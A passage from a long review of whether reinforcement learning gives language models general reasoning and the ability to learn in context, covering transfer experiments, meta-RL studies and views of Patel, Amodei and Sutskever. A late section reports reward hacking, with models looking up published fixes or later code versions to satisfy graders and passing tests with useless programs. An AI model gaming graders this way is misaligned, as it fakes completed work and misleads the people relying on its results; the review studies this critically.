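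A third experiment found more even transfer, but on an unusual task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains language models to predict what software will return when an agent acts, such as the text a terminal will print after a command. When the Qwen team ran RL on terminal data alone, the terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100. Scores in three other domains also rose: software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0), and calls to outside tools (53.5 to 58.5).

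The team concludes that RL reinforced general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, in this test the model only predicted those responses and did not act, so the result does not show that practice in a terminal makes an agent better at using a search engine.

### More kinds of task on the same budget

If breadth of training produces general reasoning, as Amodei expects, training on more task families should improve results on unfamiliar ones even when the total amount of training stays the same. Studies of this usually measure breadth by counting environments, which are programs that each set one kind of problem and check the answers. An environment therefore corresponds roughly to a task family.

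In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, including sorting numbers, solving sudoku and finding antiderivatives. They set aside 50 for testing and trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. All four models did better on the test environments as the number of training environments grew. In a separate run, a ProRL model that had stopped improving gained 3.37 points on six reasoning benchmarks after training on all 400 environments. It gained only 0.49 points when its original training was continued with over three times the compute. But the new environments also became harder as the model improved, so variety was not the only difference.

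Studies that fix the amount of data find smaller or less consistent effects of task diversity. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 programming problems from four environments improved mathematics scores more than training on 20,000 from one. *Forge* (2026) compared training on ten tasks, with 3.3 times less data per task, to training on three. The average score on untrained benchmarks was 53.6 with ten tasks and 53.0 with three. This gap is small, though the paper presents it as striking evidence for diversity.

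In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on 50 environments raised a model's average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it only to 50.4. When environments were joined into longer composite tasks, the score rose to 50.8 with 50 environments and 51.9 with 300. Practice at combining tasks therefore improved the score more than using six times as many environments did, which is similar to the result of the experiments with nested string functions.

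Training on more environments can even hurt performance. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with images as well as text. With a fixed total budget, adding environments helped only up to a point. This could have been because each environment had fewer examples, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 256 examples per environment. Success on unseen tasks still peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, although the larger set had nearly three times as much data. Success on the trained tasks also fell, so the agents were not doing worse on unseen tasks in exchange for doing better on trained ones. One possible cause is interference like that Yang and colleagues saw between science and logic.

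*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) compares 849 models trained to use software tools. As the data budget grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. This finding concerns training data and may not be specific to RL.

Even if training on more task families improved transfer, that would not show that the model had learned general reasoning, because a larger set is more likely to include a family that resembles the test. Zeng and colleagues drew their training and test environments at random from the same collection, so a model with 256 narrow skills could do well on many of the test environments. Plotting the gain against the distance from the nearest training task would help to distinguish general reasoning from narrow skills. *CrossEnv* (2026) does a similar analysis for tool-using agents and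 reports gains on less similar tasks too, but it judges similarity by the wording of the instructions, which may differ even when the procedure is the same.

### Other explanations for transfer

A model can score better in a new subject because it has learned to present its answers properly. In Yang and colleagues' study, the base model scored 8% to 11% on GPQA, a four-option test where guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%. That gain is poor evidence of better scientific reasoning because the score is still below guessing. The copy trained on science got practice in the test's format, because its training questions were also multiple-choice.

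CoQA, the source of most of the average gain in Cheng and colleagues' study, has a similar weakness. It scores an answer by how closely its words match a short reference answer, so a correct answer surrounded by other text loses marks. Format can also lower an RL-trained model's score. In one ToolUse example, the base model made a single correct call to an axolotl-facts tool. The RL-trained model made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, which counted as a failure.

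Format cannot explain every change in score. The team scored MC-TACO by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers, so the layout of a written response had no effect. Qwen gained 13.5 points on this benchmark, though Gemma lost 8.4.

The BoxNet result is also too large to be explained by more readable answers alone. If RL had only made readable answers more common, by the same factor on every puzzle, the 2.6-fold rise in pass@1 would make 1,024 attempts after RL equivalent to about 2,600 before it. The base model gained only about 4 points from 256 to 1,024 attempts, so at that rate it would reach about 37% with 2,600. The RL-trained model reached 51% with 1,024, so RL helped most on puzzles the base model rarely solved. On this one task, mathematics training seems to have improved something beyond mathematics and presentation.

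Longer answers are harder to rule out as an explanation for the transfer. The average length of Cheng and colleagues' rollouts grew during training, and a model that writes more has more room to reason in any subject. They gave the base and RL-trained models the same token limit, but the two could still use different numbers of tokens. A stricter test would stop the RL-trained model at the base model's usual length, or let the base model use the extra tokens to make several attempts and vote on the answer. Length alone is unlikely to explain the transfer, since inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made answers worse in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment.

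Shared tools may explain part of the transfer in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Software engineering tasks involve terminal commands, so practice at predicting terminal output should help directly. Web search has little in common with a terminal, yet its score rose by 11.8 points. The model may have learned what kind of prediction scores well in any domain. A language-model judge scored every domain on the same five qualities (format, factuality, consistency, realism and completeness), and the main part of the training reward used those qualities too. The gains also appeared within ten steps, which is very fast for learning how websites behave. Separate scores for the five qualities would help show whether the predictions also became more accurate.

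Yang and colleagues suggest that mathematics improved after any training because Qwen had read so much of it in pre-training, while logic and puzzles were rarer. They did not test this, but it agrees with the controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in which RL failed in settings that the pre-training text barely covered. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) changed what a model knew before RL by fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, written with several approaches. RL then gave better results in mathematics, and also in programming and reasoning about stories.

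Exposure counts against the idea that RL created the ability, but not against the idea that the ability is general. Two results limit the case for generality. The same mathematics training that improved Qwen's planning made Gemma's worse, and logic improved greatly only when the model practised logic.

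## Learning from experience within the context window

In the transfer studies, a model started every attempt with no record of earlier ones. To test whether RL teaches a model to learn from experience, researchers keep its earlier attempts at a task in the context window and let it try again. They can also reward the model for how well it does over the whole series, which is the idea behind meta-RL.

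### An outer loop that trains an inner loop

Two teams published this form of meta-RL in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the best RL systems at the time needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed the gap to the systems' lack of prior knowledge and used RL to supply that knowledge.

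Their agent was a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

1. The training program draws a task at random from a large set, such as a maze with a new layout.
2. The network makes several attempts at that task. At every step it receives what it can see, its last action, the reward, and a signal that shows whether the attempt has ended.
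3. The hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next and resets only when a new task begins.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts.

The outer loop changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The inner loop runs during the attempts at a single task, when the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. In a language model, the text in the context window takes the place of the hidden state.

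If *G*₁ is the reward from the first attempt, *G*₂ the reward from the second, and so on up to *n* attempts, the outer loop maximises

average over tasks of (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ).

Ordinary RL maximises the average of *G*₁ alone. Suppose a prize is always behind the same one of four doors, and the agent can open one door per attempt. An agent that guesses at random wins 25% of the time, or one prize in four attempts on average. An agent that remembers what it found behind each door wins 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time on successive attempts, or 2.5 prizes in total on average. Ordinary RL would not favour the agent that learns, because both do equally well on the first attempt. Meta-RL would, even though its objective has no explicit term for exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that the need to explore follows from adding up the rewards.

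Duan and colleagues tested their method on simulated slot machines with several arms, each paying out with its own unknown probability. The agent must divide its pulls between finding the best arm and using it. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average. Random pulling won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, won 82.8 times. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the Gittins index (438.9 wins against 463.7). But the same network matched the Gittins index after supervised training on that method's choices, so it could carry out a better learning procedure than the one RL had found.

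In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the other team, at DeepMind, trained a network to play slot machines with two arms. With its weights frozen, the network beat two standard algorithms. When the researchers withheld information about its rewards, it did no better than chance, so its success depended on feedback from earlier pulls.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the outer loop succeeds completely, the inner loop imitates the best possible learner for the training distribution. This does not imply that the inner loop will learn well on other kinds of task, so meta-RL can produce a learner as narrow as Harlow's monkeys.

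### In-context regret and a comparison of two agents

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* scores a series of *T* attempts by in-context regret, the reward an agent missed while it was still learning:

regret = *T* × *B* − average of (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*_T).

Here *B* is the best average reward per attempt that any strategy could earn on the task, including one that already fits the task's hidden details. Some regret is therefore unavoidable for an agent that has to discover those details. With the four doors, *B* is 1, and even the agent with a perfect memory has a regret of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

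Neither regret nor average success is enough to show learning. In the table below, two agents each make four attempts at many tasks, and *B* is again 1.

| Attempt | Steady agent, success rate | Steady agent, regret so far | Improving agent, success rate | Improving agent, regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
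| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Both agents average a success rate of 0.5 and finish with a regret of 2.0, but only the improving agent has learned anything. The steady agent's regret grows by 0.5 with every attempt, while the improving agent's grows by 0.8, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If each kept its last success rate for a fifth attempt, the improving agent would have the lower regret, at 2.2 compared with 2.5.

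An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every attempt has a regret of only 0.8 after four attempts, even though it does not improve from one attempt to the next. Regret is *T* × *B* minus total reward, and *T* × *B* is the same for every agent, so minimising regret means maximising total reward. A model can do that just by getting better at first attempts. A meta-RL study therefore needs to report the success rate at each attempt to show that its model learned to learn.

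### Repeated attempts at one task

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-4B with a meta-RL method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task and stops when it succeeds. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, then starts again from the same position with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context.

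Each attempt gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 for each attempt further ahead. If the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the first gets a credit of 0.6 instead of the zero it would get in ordinary RL.

The team compared LaMer with ordinary RL, training both with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO. For each task, ordinary RL used 24 separate attempts, and LaMer used eight series of up to three attempts. This matched the amount of data, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a series have to run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one and three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop simulates shopping on a website.

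| Training | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | MineSweeper, 1 | MineSweeper, 3 | Webshop, 1 | Webshop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary RL | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Meta-RL | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-RL model did worse than the ordinary RL model on the first attempt but much better within three attempts. By the third attempt, it had solved 54% of the MineSweeper boards it failed at first, compared with 6% for the ordinary RL model.

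These figures do not prove that the model learned from its failures. A model that solves 44.1% of boards on average could solve up to 82.5% within three independent attempts if all the boards were equally hard for it. The figure of 74.4% is below that limit, as are the figures for the other two tasks. Jiang and colleagues also found that the meta-RL model's play varied more than the ordinary model's, so some of its later successes may come only from trying different moves.

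Their comparison of two kinds of memory gives better evidence of learning. They trained one version that carried over only its earlier moves and another that carried over only its reflections. Within three attempts, the version with reflections solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 34.8% for the version with moves, so what the model carried over clearly affected its performance. A more direct test would erase the record between attempts and leave the model otherwise unchanged, much as the DeepMind team removed the reward signal.

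In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on types of chore that the team had left out of training. It completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. However, the training tasks included heating an object and putting it somewhere, which is very similar to cooling one. The team also gives only one success rate per type of chore, so the gain could come from better first attempts.

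### Games left out of training

The team that proposed in-context regret tested whether the ability to learn within the context window carries over to games not used in training. They used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward was the number of successes. The test games were Maze, where the model sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it works out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same five games with ordinary RL, which rewarded each attempt separately. The table shows success rates on the third attempt.

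| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary RL | 45% | 21% |
| Meta-RL (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt on both games. The model trained by ordinary RL succeeded more often than the untrained model on the first attempt, but its success rate levelled off or fell on later attempts. So ORBIT's advantage does not come only from better first attempts.

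Mastermind may not be very new to the model, because it resembles Wordle, one of the training games. In both, the player must find a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, and can do so by ruling out every candidate that conflicts with the feedback. This similarity cannot explain the gap between the two training methods, because the copy trained by ordinary RL had also practised Wordle, but it makes the result weaker evidence of a general ability to learn. On Maze, which is not as similar to any of the training games, meta-RL led ordinary RL by only 10 points.

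In a further experiment with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, larger models gained most on the third attempt, and the largest did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But for this experiment, the team chose each model's training snapshot by its third-attempt success on the test games, so the results are somewhat better than they would be on new games.

### Learning from a teacher's words

In conversation, feedback usually comes as words rather than a score. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained a model to learn from such feedback. A "student" model tries to solve a problem with guidance from a "teacher" that sees the correct answer. In the simplest case, the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. In the inner loop, the student uses the teacher's comments to improve its answer. In the outer loop, GRPO trains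 the student with a reward for solving the problem within four turns.

The researchers trained one copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT in conversation on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They trained another copy by ordinary RL on single answers, with four times as many attempts per problem to make up for the shorter rollouts. The two copies did about equally well on the first turn, but the one trained in conversation pulled further ahead with each turn. It kept improving for up to ten turns, although it had trained with only four.

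The ability carried over to programming, where the teacher saw test results for the student's code instead of a correct answer. The model trained on mathematics conversations did no better than the untrained model on its first program, but it improved more over the conversation, as the third claim predicts. Training on programming also helped the model use feedback in mathematics.

The student may have learned to get the answer out of a teacher who knows it. A separate test reduces this concern because its simulated user does nothing but reveal the problem one piece at a time.

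| Training | Mathematics, complete problem | Mathematics, problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary RL | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| RL on conversations | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Both kinds of RL helped about equally when the model saw the whole problem at once. When the information arrived in pieces, only conversation training clearly helped, although a large gap remained between the two versions of the test.

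RL on conversations was slow to teach the model to ask questions, so the researchers first fine-tuned a copy on conversations into which they had inserted useful questions. After RL, this copy was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for missing information. RL maintained the behavior, but much of the initial increase came from the fine-tuning examples.

### Notes that carry over between different tasks

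An agent that repeats the same task can do well by remembering one good solution. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent a series of different tasks in one environment, so it had to work out what they had in common. After each task, the agent wrote a note about the environment, and the system added it to the prompt for the next task.

In one of the games, the agent crosses a frozen lake while avoiding holes. It moves by pressing A, B, C or D, and each new environment randomly assigns these buttons to the four directions. The agent cannot know the assignment on the first task, so if it starts with holes on three sides, it falls in on its first move 75% of the time. A good note records what each button does.

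The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on series of four such tasks. The score for each task or note was the average reward from that point to the end of the series, so a note earned credit when it helped with later tasks. Training made the model better at playing, raising success on the first task from 18% to 45% and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. It also made the model better at learning within a series, as the improvement from the first task to the fourth grew from 10 points to 31, and the relative drop in the failure rate grew from 12% to 56%.

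The results are less clear on other kinds of task. After training only on the frozen lake, the model did better on simulated computer-terminal tasks, but it did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones. The researchers think this is because the tasks in a series had little in common. They suggest that the overall gain came instead from the model getting better at using information within a single task. When it repeated the same terminal task several times, its later attempts did improve.

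The team also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three simulated science and engineering problems. In one, the agent looks for low-cost paths across a grid, and each task reveals some of the costs. Before training, the model did worse on later tasks than on the first despite having more information, so its notes and the revealed costs seem to have misled it. After training, its results improved over the series. On all three problems, it came close to Qwen3.8-Max, a leading model from the same company, which the team ran at low reasoning effort.

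The main experiments don't include a comparison model trained with ordinary RL on the same tasks. They show that training on whole series can make a model's notes useful, but not how much of the gain on later tasks ordinary RL would have produced.

### A learning loop inside one long answer

A single answer can also contain several attempts. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that RL with right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model to link abilities it already has, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it. Each round resembles one attempt in meta-RL, except that the model checks its own work instead of receiving outside feedback.

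They think this works when a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them. Suppose each new try has a 20% chance of being right and the model always recognises a right one. Five tries then succeed 67% of the time, and ten tries 89%. Longer answers earn more reward, so RL makes them more common, and the model may eventually produce chains of tries that the base model would almost never have written.

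Setlur and Kumar accept that RL often only sharpens the base model, and they expect this when training uses short answers (under about 8,000 tokens), a narrow set of problems and right-or-wrong rewards. In their earlier work under such conditions, models trained with RL rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in many attempts. When they also rewarded intermediate progress, the trained model solved many of the problems that a fine-tuned model had failed in 256 attempts. They also report that a model trained to link its abilities can solve harder problems when it has more tokens than it had in training.

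The experiment with rewards for progress supports their view that RL can go beyond sharpening, but it changed the reward and did not isolate an inner loop. The benefit of longer answers is closer to their claim, but in the example above every try has the same 20% chance, so the model searches more without learning. Learning would require later tries to improve because of what the model found out in earlier ones. To measure that, researchers could stop the model after each round, grade its current answer, and compare the results with those from the same number of fresh tries. Under the rule that only a submitted answer counts as an attempt, even improvement within one answer would count as general reasoning.

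### What ordinary RL does to in-context learning

Most RL for language models still rewards each attempt separately. This might harm in-context learning by making a model's answers less varied, or help by making the model better at checking and at drawing conclusions from what it reads. Researchers can test this fairly directly by measuring the comparison models in the meta-RL studies against the same models before RL.

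In Cook and colleagues' comparison, ordinary RL had almost no effect on scores when problems arrived in pieces. It raised the mathematics score by 1.0 point and the programming score by 0.1, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that common kinds of post-training may weaken a model's use of feedback, but their own RL run did not do so.

In the ORBIT team's comparison, ordinary RL doubled third-attempt success on Maze, though the model did not keep improving from one attempt to the next. On Mastermind, third-attempt success fell by 6 points, but with 256 test games, that drop could be chance. After a failed first attempt, the model trained by ordinary RL visited an average of 4.1 new positions on its second, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model and 4.7 for the one trained with ORBIT. So ordinary RL did not make this model repeat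 its mistakes, whereas the models that Liu, Wang and colleagues told to "try again" after wrong answers did repeat theirs.

In the LaMer results, ordinary RL also had almost no effect on how often the model recovered from a failed first attempt. Of the tasks it failed at first, Qwen3-4B before training solved 6.5% in Sokoban and 4.3% in MineSweeper by its third attempt. After ordinary RL, it solved 4.3% and 6.5%. However, the tasks that a better player still fails at first are harder, so similar percentages could hide some improvement.

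Ordinary RL can include tasks that give the model feedback within a single attempt. A software agent, for example, receives error messages and other feedback many times during a long attempt, and rewarding the final result can teach it to use them. This may be why the agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained by rewarding single attempts became better at recovering from inserted mistakes.

In these studies, meta-RL improved small models' later attempts more than ordinary RL did, on a handful of games, simulated tasks and conversations. Ordinary RL on single attempts has not reliably improved or harmed learning in context. It is unknown whether the much larger RL runs at leading companies, which use long agent tasks of many kinds, produce the ability to learn in context without rewarding linked attempts. It is also unclear how much of this ability meta-RL creates, because base models can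 already learn from context to some extent, and these studies did not sample them enough to show that they could not produce the trained models' strategies.

### Learning faster from later training

A model can also learn a new task through further training, which changes its weights. RL might speed up that kind of learning even if it doesn't improve learning in context. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested this with a design from animal research in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them.

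The experiment used two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B in place of animals. Each copy played a game in which it pressed button A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for pressing B and then A, and only occasionally for anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. After 64 updates, Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the training algorithm, so only the weights carried over. Both copies then trained on a version of the game with new buttons and various target sequences.

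In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster than its twin, whose rewards had been unrelated to its answers. Averaged over the early and later stages of training, its score rose 4.0 points more (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2), though both eventually reached the same level. On two of the target sequences, the faster learner had started behind. Copies that had received no rewards in the first game learned about as fast as those given unrelated rewards, so rewards that depended on the answers had helped and unrelated rewards had done little harm.

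The two copies had also practised different answers, because the rewards affected what each one pressed. When Schulz trained other copies to imitate the first copy's answers without its rewards, they gained 3.4 points over the unrewarded copies, while the rewarded ones gained 3.8. Practice could therefore explain most of the benefit in this experiment.

A second experiment removed that difference. Both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received two rewards for every eight answers. One copy was always rewarded for the same sequence of buttons, while the other was rewarded at random. The new task had three options, three steps and a different prompt, and this time the copies trained on correct answers. The copy with consistent rewards again learned faster in all 16 pairs, gaining 8.7 points more over the first eight updates.

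It also began the new task 2.9 points ahead, which may have made its probability of a correct answer rise faster. Schulz does not settle whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers or only training that consistently pushes the model in one direction. Consistent rewards strengthen the same sequence every time, whereas random rewards push a model towards one sequence and then another.

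These experiments used two small models, simple button games and a rule that the models had already learned before the rewards began. If larger models behave the same way, ordinary RL could make a model quicker to fine-tune on a new task without making it better at learning from its context. Meta-RL might do the reverse. All the meta-RL studies froze the weights during their tests, so they did not measure how quickly their models would learn from further training.

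## What frontier laboratories say and what their models show

The companies with the largest RL runs publish few controlled experiments on them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies' leaders say, which training tasks the companies buy, and how their models score on public tests.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that it makes little sense to expect human-level AI soon and also to be enthusiastic about scaling up RL. By human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means something like a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument has five steps:

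1. AI companies pay for RL tasks that teach models to use particular programs, such as a web browser or Excel.
2. People don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use, because they learn on the job.
3. Models will either soon learn on the job as people do, or they won't.
4. If they will, training them on particular programs in advance is pointless.
5. If they won't, AGI is not close, because most jobs depend on skills that a worker picks up while doing them.

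To support the last step, Patel recounts a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and the researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and Patel argues that it isn't worthwhile to build a separate training process for every such small task. Patel also quotes the blogger Beren Millidge, who compares hiring experts to write training examples with building the expert systems of an earlier era, when developers paid experts to program their knowledge in directly. The scale of the current effort made Millidge expect AGI somewhat later than before.

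The weakest step in Patel's argument is the claim that advance training is pointless for a good learner. Suppose it costs $2 million to train a model to use a spreadsheet program, and a good learner would otherwise spend $5 of computing power learning the program afresh for each user. Advance training then pays for itself at 400,000 users, though it would never do so for one laboratory's way of preparing slides. Patel anticipates this objection and accepts it for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answers that most jobs need many company-specific skills, which models have no reliable way to acquire. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about what models can do now. The purchase of Excel tasks doesn't support it, because Excel has so many users that even a company with a fast-learning model might want to train for it.

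The argument also treats learning on the job as all or nothing. Patel himself expects continual learning, which builds up over weeks or months of work, to arrive gradually and take another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. A model that learns more slowly than a person would still benefit from practice beforehand.

Finally, the dilemma depends on the skills claim, in this case that RL on Excel tasks mainly teaches Excel. If practice with many programs helps a model learn a new one faster, as the meta-RL experiments suggest for small models and a few games, the training that Patel calls pointless could produce the learner he has in mind.

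Some people who expect AGI within five years told Patel that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do this. He also sees the companies' training of models to make PowerPoint slides as evidence against this view, because an AI researcher doesn't need that skill. But a company that sells to offices has reason to train its models on slides whatever it believes about automated research.

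### Amodei's answer

When Patel put the dilemma to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei rejected its first assumption, saying that RL environments are not meant to cover every skill. He recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on roughly a billion words of literary text, and that models trained on such narrow collections did not get much better at predicting other kinds of writing. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He said RL has broadened in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalise increasingly well.

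The history of GPT-2 is only indirect evidence for this prediction about RL. The largest version of GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1, so the variety of the training data was not the only thing that changed. A web scrape contains text that millions of people wrote for their own purposes, whereas somebody has to design each RL environment and its grader. OpenAI could measure how well GPT-1 predicted kinds of text it hadn't trained on. The equivalent for RL would be to measure a model's success in environments left out of training, and Amodei gave no such results. He said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures.

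Public studies that varied the number of environments on a fixed budget found that adding environments brought small or uneven benefits. They used at most a few hundred environments and mostly small models, so they don't refute Amodei, but they give little reason to assume that the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 will happen again.

Amodei also doubted that models need to learn on the job, as people do, to be very useful. He described learning in the context window as a weaker, shorter-term version of a person's learning at work, and said a million tokens can hold days of such learning. In programming, for example, a new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. He said a model has no such record to read of what a video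 editor learns about Patel's tastes over six months.

Amodei's reply leaves unclear how much RL contributes to the ability to learn in context. He called treating RL differently from pre-training a red herring here, and he credited that ability to trained models in general. He may be right that models trained both ways learn well from a long context, even if RL added little to that ability.

### The drilled student and the talented one

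Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, is more sceptical about generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

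He used the comparison to explain why models did well on difficult tests yet made elementary mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model brings back the old one. He suggested that RL may make models too narrowly focused. He also suspected that developers take ideas for RL tasks from the tests they want to do well on, which would raise scores without a matching gain elsewhere.

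The comparison shows that a high score after enormous practice is weaker evidence of general ability than the same score after a little. It is less useful as evidence about the effects of practice, because the student who excels after 100 hours was probably more talented to begin with and would probably still be the better programmer after 10,000 hours. It gives no reason to think that the drilled student would have had a better career by practising less.

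Patel asked what corresponds to the talented student's life before those 100 hours. He suggested that pre-training could itself be a form of drilling, with the 10,000 hours of practice already contained in the text. Sutskever said he didn't think pre-training had a human counterpart. His view that models generalise much worse than people therefore applies to both pre-training and RL, and it doesn't show that RL is the cause.

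### What laboratories buy

A market for RL tasks has developed. For an article published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and at large and small AI developers. An environment in this market is often a copy of a program or website, together with the actions a model can take in it. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

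| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power spent on one task during RL | About $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

At these prices, 500 spreadsheet tasks at $2,000 each would cost about $2.2 million including computing power, close to the figure in the example above. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, Barber and Denain also cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Companies could buy environments on this scale as a hedge, without having decided whether RL generalises.

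Laboratories buy tasks partly for commercial reasons. Mathematics and programming came first, and demand is now growing for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said laboratories look for valuable tasks whose results they can quantify. Others cared about transfer to other abilities. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well, and a researcher wanted tasks that share common skills. Either motive can lead a laboratory to buy the same tasks, so we can't tell from a list of purchases whether Patel or Amodei is right about the purpose.

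The buyers' standards for difficulty are better evidence on whether training elicits existing abilities or creates new ones. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts before training, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A model can already solve such tasks given a few hundred attempts, so much of what laboratories pay for is practice at things their models can sometimes do. But one interviewee recommended including some tasks with a success rate of zero, because they become learnable after training on easier ones. This matches the controlled experiments, where practice on moderately hard problems made harder ones solvable.

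These reports come from a small group of mostly anonymous people, many of whom sell environments. They are good evidence of what customers ask for but much weaker evidence of what the models learn.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

The interviewees' greatest concern about quality was reward hacking, even though, according to Barber and Denain, models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. A model that has to fix a bug may search for a published solution, or look through the project's history for a later version that contains the fix. One founder said that it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader resistant to such tricks.

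This suggests another account of what RL teaches, in which a model might learn to work out what the grader will accept and produce that, whether or not it does the task. A sound grader accepts only real solutions, so satisfying the grader usually means doing the task, and the model's scores would rise much as they would under the other accounts. The habit could also spread to unfamiliar tasks with similar graders, which would look like general reasoning. If the model received its scores between attempts, it might adjust to the grader more quickly each time, which would look like learning to learn.

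This can happen even if the model has no idea of a grader. Partial credit, for example, led one of Clay and colleagues' models to settle on near-copies of the film quotation. Grader-seeking can be told apart from real competence only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, such as a program that passes its tests but is useless to the person who asked for it. Ordinary benchmarks are designed to contain few such cases.

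### Smooth scaling curves

Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks is log-linear in the length of training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If a model scores 40% after one unit of training and 50% after ten, it should score 60% after a hundred. Amodei pointed out that other companies had published such results for mathematics contests, but he showed no curve for Anthropic's own tasks.

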